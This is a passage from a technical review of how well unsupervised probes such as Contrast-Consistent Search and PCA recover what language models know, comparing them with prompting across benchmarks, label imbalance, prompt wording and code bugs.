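| Mathematics | 58.6 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 78.1 |
| Scientific reasoning | 56.2 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 74.3 |
| Tool use | 58.3 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 89.2 |

On question answering, the task closest to the original benchmark, both ways of asking the model beat CCS on all four models. On mathematics, CCS beats stated confidence on all four models, and on scientific reasoning it roughly ties with self-evaluation. On tool use, CCS is close to chance, although a labelled classifier does very well with activations from the same models.

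These scores may understate what CCS can do. Li and colleagues used a single random seed, and one CCS run can fail where another succeeds. By default, they also averaged the activations over the whole answer, while the original method reads the last token. The task is also harder because models often don't represent the right answer clearly when they make mistakes. The benchmark has no PCA probe, so we can't tell from it whether a simpler unsupervised probe would have had the same trouble.

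### Three more realistic conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of CCS and PCA alongside prompting in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the experiments in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Using Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they tested techniques on datasets that had features more prominent than truth, an uneven mix of answers, or questions with no correct answer. No technique was reliable under all three conditions.

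The prompting methods included zero-shot questions and "bootstrapped" prompts, whose worked examples use labels from the model's own earlier answers. The probes included CCS, PCA, random probes and a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Prompts and probes with correct labels for the real task served as ceilings. Activations came from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, so the choice of layer, if anything, favours CCS.

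Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One trains a probe on the CCS loss and the labelled number comparisons together, with the easy labels intended to rule out irrelevant features. The other combines 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, weighted by how well they agree with each other or perform on the easy labels. The researchers found that the remedies helped only sometimes.

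The first condition hurts most when the model strongly represents the distracting feature. On GSM8K, unusual punctuation lowered most methods' scores by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, far less than a professor's endorsement of a random answer did. In a set of online comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but nearly every method's answers matched whether it was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, while on the political statements described earlier it was the ensembles of principal components, so no method avoided both problems.

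### Uneven training sets

The numerical example from the first section shows why an uneven mix of correct and incorrect claims should hurt CCS and PCA. In that example, truth adds 1 to a text's value and falsehood subtracts 1. If a share $\pi$ of the training claims is correct, the contrast difference after centring is $4(1-\pi)$ for a correct claim and $-4\pi$ for an incorrect one, and its variance is $16\pi(1-\pi)$.

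| Share of correct claims | Difference, correct claim | Difference, incorrect claim | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | none in the set | 0 |

As the mix of correct and incorrect claims becomes more uneven, truth accounts for less of the variance, and other features can easily account for more. If the claims are all correct or all incorrect, centring removes truth completely.

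*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* confirms only half of this prediction. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, but when trained only on incorrect solutions they did as well as with a balanced set or better. This may be because the model represents some incorrect solutions as more plausible than others, which leaves some variation related to truth. Correct solutions may vary less in this way.

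A second test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. In practice, one would expect an uneven training set here, because most commands are harmless. Canavan and colleagues report that unsupervised methods did poorly even with a balanced training set, partly because of prominent features such as length. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which isn't trained on the uneven set, had an area under the ROC curve above 0.75.

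That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, where CCS could reach 0.75 after balanced training. Labels from an unrelated easy task can therefore be more useful than unlabelled examples of the real task, but this depends on the model. A flaw in the dataset could affect any of these scores. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe could distinguish many safe sequences from malicious ones by authorship.

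### Questions without a correct answer

For the third condition, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and value judgements scores in between. They measured this by comparing the variance of the mathematics scores, $G$, with the variance of all the scores together:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

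Here $P$ stands for the political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the two means. The measure is 1 if every political statement gets the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. It can also be low because a probe separates mathematics from politics. For example, it is 0.1 if both variances are 1 and the means are 4 apart.

Every method without labels for the real task scored below 0.6, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with areas above 0.8. CCS separated the examples by subject. Bootstrapped prompting ended up treating all the politically liberal answers as correct. In both cases, a user without labels would see confident scores and no sign that anything was wrong. Canavan and colleagues call this risk silent failure.

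## Which benchmark choices shaped the first picture?

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with PCA and prompting on balanced datasets, mostly using models with an encoder, and put the answer at the end of nearly every prompt. Most of these choices affected CCS and PCA alike, so they influenced how the two probes compared with prompting more than how they compared with each other. A few could have changed the ranking of CCS and PCA, though not always in favour of CCS.

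### Equal numbers of each answer

Burns and colleagues balanced the labels, so that each of the two possible answers was right for half the questions. Angsten and Hays (2023) noticed how much the method relies on this balance while trying to replicate the original paper, and explained the problem in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*.

When one answer is right more often than the other, centring removes part of the truth signal along with the average effect of the final word. In a toy example by Angsten and Hays, "yes" is the right answer to a third of the questions, and centring shifts one pair so much that its false member scores higher than its true one along the truth direction. Even a probe that has found this direction is then only 66.7% accurate.

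A larger example shows how quickly the damage grows. Suppose that, along the truth direction, the contrast difference would be 2 for a "yes" question and −2 for a "no" question in a balanced set, plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is "yes", centring subtracts a further $2(2\pi - 1)$ from every difference. A probe with its threshold at zero then has an accuracy of

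$$\pi\,\Phi(4(1-\pi)) + (1-\pi)\,\Phi(4\pi)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The last column gives the best accuracy that calibrated zero-shot prompting could achieve, since it forces an even split of answers.

| Share of "yes" answers | Probe on the truth direction | Upper limit for calibrated prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 60% | 96% | 90% |
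| 70% | 92% | 80% |
| 80% | 83% | 70% |
| 90% | 69% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

To test this on real data, Angsten and Hays took some of the original models and datasets and removed questions with one of the two answers to get the mix they wanted. On IMDB, CCS became considerably worse once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, the drop was smaller and became considerable only at 10/90. Some datasets were surprisingly robust. The example also shows little loss at first and a steep fall later. CCS may have declined less on RTE because its accuracy there was lower to begin with. Schouten and Bloem, for instance, found it close to chance on RTE with Llama-2-7b.

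The area under the ROC curve also fell on IMDB, which the example can't explain. Centring shifts every contrast difference by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order if the direction stays the same. The fall suggests that training also found a worse direction, as one would expect when truth accounts for less of the variation.

Balanced labels therefore made CCS and PCA look better than they would on many real tasks, but there is no clear sign that this balance favoured CCS over PCA. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* found that both methods did worse when all the training solutions were correct. Balance also didn't favour either probe over calibrated prompting, which depends on an even split at least as much. The fairest comparison on uneven data would be with plain zero-shot prompting, which doesn't assume any particular mix of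 labels.

Angsten and Hays also point out that balancing a dataset requires the labels that CCS is supposed to do without. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* suggests getting rough labels from a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and using them to resample the training set. This could fail if the weak classifier follows some other prominent feature.

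A simpler-looking solution is to list "positive" and "negative" in random order and end the two texts with "choice 1" and "choice 2", as Burns and colleagues did for news topics. Each choice would then be right about half the time, whatever the mix of reviews. But each choice would also stand for both words equally often, so centring would no longer remove the difference between recommending "positive" and recommending "negative". CCS and PCA could both find that difference instead of truth, because it is perfectly consistent within a pair.

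### Models that had seen the tasks before

T0's training data included all the datasets except RTE. Burns and colleagues took most of their prompts from the paper that introduced T0, so the model may have seen much of the wording too. They had good reason to leave T0 out of the averages, because its 90.5% accuracy with calibrated prompting is not really a zero-shot result.

Excluding T0 raised CCS's lead over calibrated prompting from 1.2 points to 4.0. The paper's abstract attributes the 4-point lead to six models, but it is the average over five. The exclusion also reduced CCS's lead over PCA, because the top-component method did so badly on T0.

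UnifiedQA's training data included BoolQ, but this can't have changed the overall averages much. BoolQ is one of ten datasets and UnifiedQA is one of five models, so even a 20-point boost to UnifiedQA's BoolQ score would raise the overall average by only 0.4 points.

UnifiedQA's general training in answering questions probably matters more. This training, applied to T5, raised accuracy by 10.6 points for CCS, 10.5 for the top-component method and 21.6 for calibrated prompting. In a reply to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Burns recommended also studying models without this kind of training, such as T5 or plain DeBERTa.

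Contrast-pair methods in general would probably have had lower average scores if the benchmark had included more purely autoregressive models. GPT-J was the only one of the six models of this type, meaning that it has no encoder and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most large language models now work this way. In the original results on GPT-J, the three unsupervised methods (CCS, the top-component method and bimodal search) all scored between 59% and 62%, while the supervised probe reached 78%.

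In a study for a 2023 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models. They improved its performance by replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen, and examined the effect of putting several worked examples in the prompt. They also added "early exit" baselines, which take the model's answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one.

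A prompt's answer comes from the end of the network, but a probe can read any layer, so early exit makes the comparison with prompting fairer. On T5 and UnifiedQA, the CCS probes read the encoder, which comes before the decoder that writes the answer. If intermediate layers hold better answers than the output does, some of CCS's lead over prompting comes from the layer it reads rather than its search method.

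The choice of layer could also have favoured CCS over PCA. Burns and colleagues used the CCS loss to choose between encoder and decoder activations, and those activations may not have been the better ones for PCA. Their layer-by-layer results cover only CCS and the supervised probe, so they don't show whether PCA would have done better at other layers.

### Easy tasks and tasks near chance

In the original results, CCS's average accuracy of 71.2% was closer to a mixture of successes and failures than to moderate accuracy on every dataset. With DeBERTa, CCS was about 94% accurate on Amazon reviews, 15 points above its average for that model. With GPT-J, it averaged 61.7%. If it had reached 90% on the two review datasets, it would have averaged only about 55% on the other eight.

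Schouten and Bloem's results on Llama-2-7b show the same thing more directly. At the answer token, CCS averaged 82% across their nine datasets, but 96% on the five easiest and 66% on the other four.

Such a mixture hides differences between CCS and PCA. The two methods can't differ much on datasets where both score near 95% or both score near 50%, so any sizeable gap has to come from a few datasets in between. A two-point average lead over ten datasets could come from a 20-point lead on one of them. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the full stop, three of the nine datasets accounted for 93% of CCS's total lead over PCA.

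Datasets that no method can solve make CCS and PCA look slightly better relative to prompting. The sign choice raises a useless probe's accuracy to about 52% on 400 test questions, while prompting gets no such increase. If four of the ten datasets had been unsolvable, this would have added about 0.8 points to the unsupervised probes' average accuracies.

Later researchers mostly avoided hard datasets, but they used different rules. Roger kept datasets on which a supervised probe reached 90% accuracy, which can include datasets where CCS fails. Farquhar and colleagues dropped some datasets because the original paper had reported poor accuracy on them, which is more likely to remove cases where one unsupervised method fails and another succeeds. The close agreement between CCS and PCA on the three datasets they used is therefore weaker evidence that the methods would agree on the other seven.

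The original paper also provides evidence that easy datasets are useful for training. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews and tested it on the other datasets, accuracy averaged 71.8%, compared with 71.2% for probes trained on each dataset separately. They still centred each dataset separately, so the procedure needs some unlabelled questions from the new task. They suggest that true and false answers differ more clearly on simple tasks. Testing each probe only on the task it was trained on may therefore underestimate how well CCS, and perhaps PCA, can do on harder tasks.

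### How the question is worded

The main results were averaged over about nine prompts per dataset, which protected them from one lucky or unlucky wording. The experiment with very few contrast pairs had less protection because, for each model and dataset, Burns and colleagues trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which can't be identified without labels. They tested on all the prompts, but someone with no labels might do worse with a single training pair.

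In the TruthfulQA experiment described earlier, Farquhar and colleagues attached either a true or a false answer to each question, asked whether the answer was true, and ended the two texts of each contrast pair with "True" and "False". They tried three prompts:

- The default prompt contained only the question, the proposed answer and the request for a judgement.
- The "literal" prompt began by asking for a literal reading of each question and careful research that avoids common myths.
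- The "professor" prompt gave the same instructions but presented them as instructions to a Professor Smith.

The researchers took the instructions word for word from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, so they are less likely to have searched for a wording that produced the effect they wanted.

The two careful prompts helped PCA and k-means the most on Chinchilla. A plot of its activations showed no grouping by truth with the default prompt and somewhat clearer groups with the others. The effect was less consistent on other models. On T5, most accuracies stayed at chance with every prompt. On the instruction-tuned T5, k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt.

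Farquhar and colleagues regard these instructions as irrelevant to what the model knows, so they think a method that detects knowledge should not depend on them. This standard may be too strict for any probe. Burns and colleagues stated from the start that CCS requires the model to evaluate whether a text is true while reading it, and an instruction to avoid myths could make the model do so. In practice, though, someone without labels can't tell which wording has had that effect.

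PCA gained more than CCS from the literal prompt, so a benchmark that used only the default prompt would make CCS look better relative to PCA. The CommonClaim results on Mistral-7B follow the same pattern. TruthfulQA was not among the original ten datasets, so these results show that wording can change the ranking, but not that it did so in 2022.

### What comes after the answer

In nearly all the original experiments, the probe read the activation at the proposed answer, which came last in the prompt. This format let Burns and colleagues use the same prompts for zero-shot answers. Roger suspected that it also made the task easier for CCS. If a probe detects truth, it should still work when a few more words follow the answer.

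*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports a test of three text endings: a full stop, "That's right!", and "Mark for this question:", which invites a judgement. Roger read the activations at the last token of the text with the ending added, both in the last layer and eight layers earlier.

| Model and layer | Effect of the added endings on CCS |
|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, last encoder layer | None |
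| UnifiedQA, eight layers earlier | None |
| GPT-J, last layer | None for a full stop, much worse with the longer endings |
| GPT-J, eight layers earlier | Better than the last layer when the ending is distracting |

The supervised probe still did well on GPT-J's last layer, so the information was present, but CCS no longer found it. Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer mainly contains what the model needs to predict the next token. Right after an answer, that may depend on whether the answer was correct. After "Mark for this question:", the model has to predict something else. UnifiedQA's encoder prepares information for the decoder instead of predicting the next token, so its last layer should keep more of what the encoder has computed.

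If this explanation were right, logistic regression should also perform worse on GPT-J's last layer, but it did not, and Roger could not explain why. The extra words may bring in other features that are more prominent than truth. A supervised probe can use labels to learn to ignore those features, but CCS is trained without labels.

Putting the answer last therefore made CCS look better relative to supervised probes, at least on GPT-J. It may have helped PCA even more. Roger didn't test PCA, but on Schouten and Bloem's data, adding just a full stop made PCA fail on three datasets while CCS still worked. This is the clearest example here of a choice that may have inflated PCA's results. For autoregressive models, Roger recommends using layers before the last one.

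### The figure and the code

The opening histogram by Burns and colleagues shows CCS's answers to the questions it was trained on. This did not affect the published accuracies, which come from the 40% of questions set aside for testing.

Burns and Ye released two versions of their code. According to Roger, they ran their experiments with the version in a zip file, while the other version is in a GitHub repository. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an online list, describes faults in both.

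The most serious fault in the repository is a missing sigmoid, which means a probe's outputs can fall outside the range 0 to 1. The repository also had an indentation error in its training loop, since fixed, and didn't rescale the activations by default. These faults could have misled anyone who tried to replicate CCS from the repository, but they could not have changed the published figures if those came from the zip file, as Roger's account implies.

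For GPT-J, the code in the zip file wrongly added a space and an end-of-text token after each proposed answer. A probe that reads the last token would then read the end-of-text token instead of the answer. Roger's tests show that GPT-J's last layer can be sensitive to what follows the answer, so the fault may have lowered the scores of CCS and PCA on this model. If so, it made the probes look worse compared with prompting.

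The fault could also have changed the gap between CCS and PCA, but not by much on average. CCS led the top-component method by 1.8 points on GPT-J in the first set of results. If the fault caused that entire lead, correcting it would reduce the five-model average lead from 2.0 points to 1.6. Neither the list nor Roger's post gives corrected figures, so the effect is unknown. The revision of the simple methods' scores between versions of the paper made a larger difference, reducing the average lead to 1.1 points.

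*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* also criticizes the code for centring the activations before splitting the questions into training and test sets. This lets the test questions influence the means, but it uses no labels and should hardly matter. When 600 questions are drawn at random from a balanced set of 1,000, the share of "yes" answers typically differs from 50% by about 1.3 points. In the numerical example above, that would shift the contrast differences by 0.05, compared with their typical size of 2.

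The method of rescaling the activations is more likely to affect the ranking. According to the list, the code rescales whole vectors, although the paper had described rescaling each entry separately. The paper's appendix now describes whole-vector rescaling too. Dividing all entries by the same number leaves the direction of greatest variance unchanged. Dividing each entry by its own standard deviation, as Farquhar and colleagues did, can change that direction completely, because entries that vary a lot no longer have more influence on it. CCS can partly compensate by adjusting its weights. This difference in rescaling may have contributed to PCA's stronger results in the Google DeepMind experiments, but nobody has isolated its effect.

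CCS can be accurate even without these faults. Roger corrected the code and still found 92% accuracy for a single CCS probe on the datasets that UnifiedQA could solve. Farquhar and colleagues also obtained high accuracy on ordinary IMDB prompts with a different model.

### Do newer studies report the missing baselines?

The original paper included PCA on the same activations, but not a random probe or the results of every seed, which would also have made the first results easier to interpret. Later studies vary in which of the three they include.

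| Study | PCA | Random probe | CCS seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes | No | Lowest-loss run of ten |
| Roger | No | Yes | Ten |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | All 50 |
| Schouten and Bloem | Yes | No | Mean and range of 30 |
| *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* | No | No | Average of ten |

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal presented the last of these at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They used CCS to test whether models internally separate harmful statements, such as stereotypes about a group, from safe ones. They appended "Yes" and "No" to each statement, trained a CCS probe and checked whether its answers stayed coherent when a statement was reversed. They tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

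The probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. These figures are hard to judge without a random probe for comparison, since untrained probes averaged 75% on Roger's easy datasets. Averaging ten runs also hides how much the runs differ.

As a different kind of control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removes the negation but keeps the shape of the sentence. Accuracy fell in models that had separated the statements well, so the probes depended on the meaning of the negation and not only on the form of the sentence. But PCA might well show the same drop, because the change affects the activations that both methods read. The control supports the claim that these models represent the difference between the statements,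 but it doesn't show whether CCS is needed to find it.
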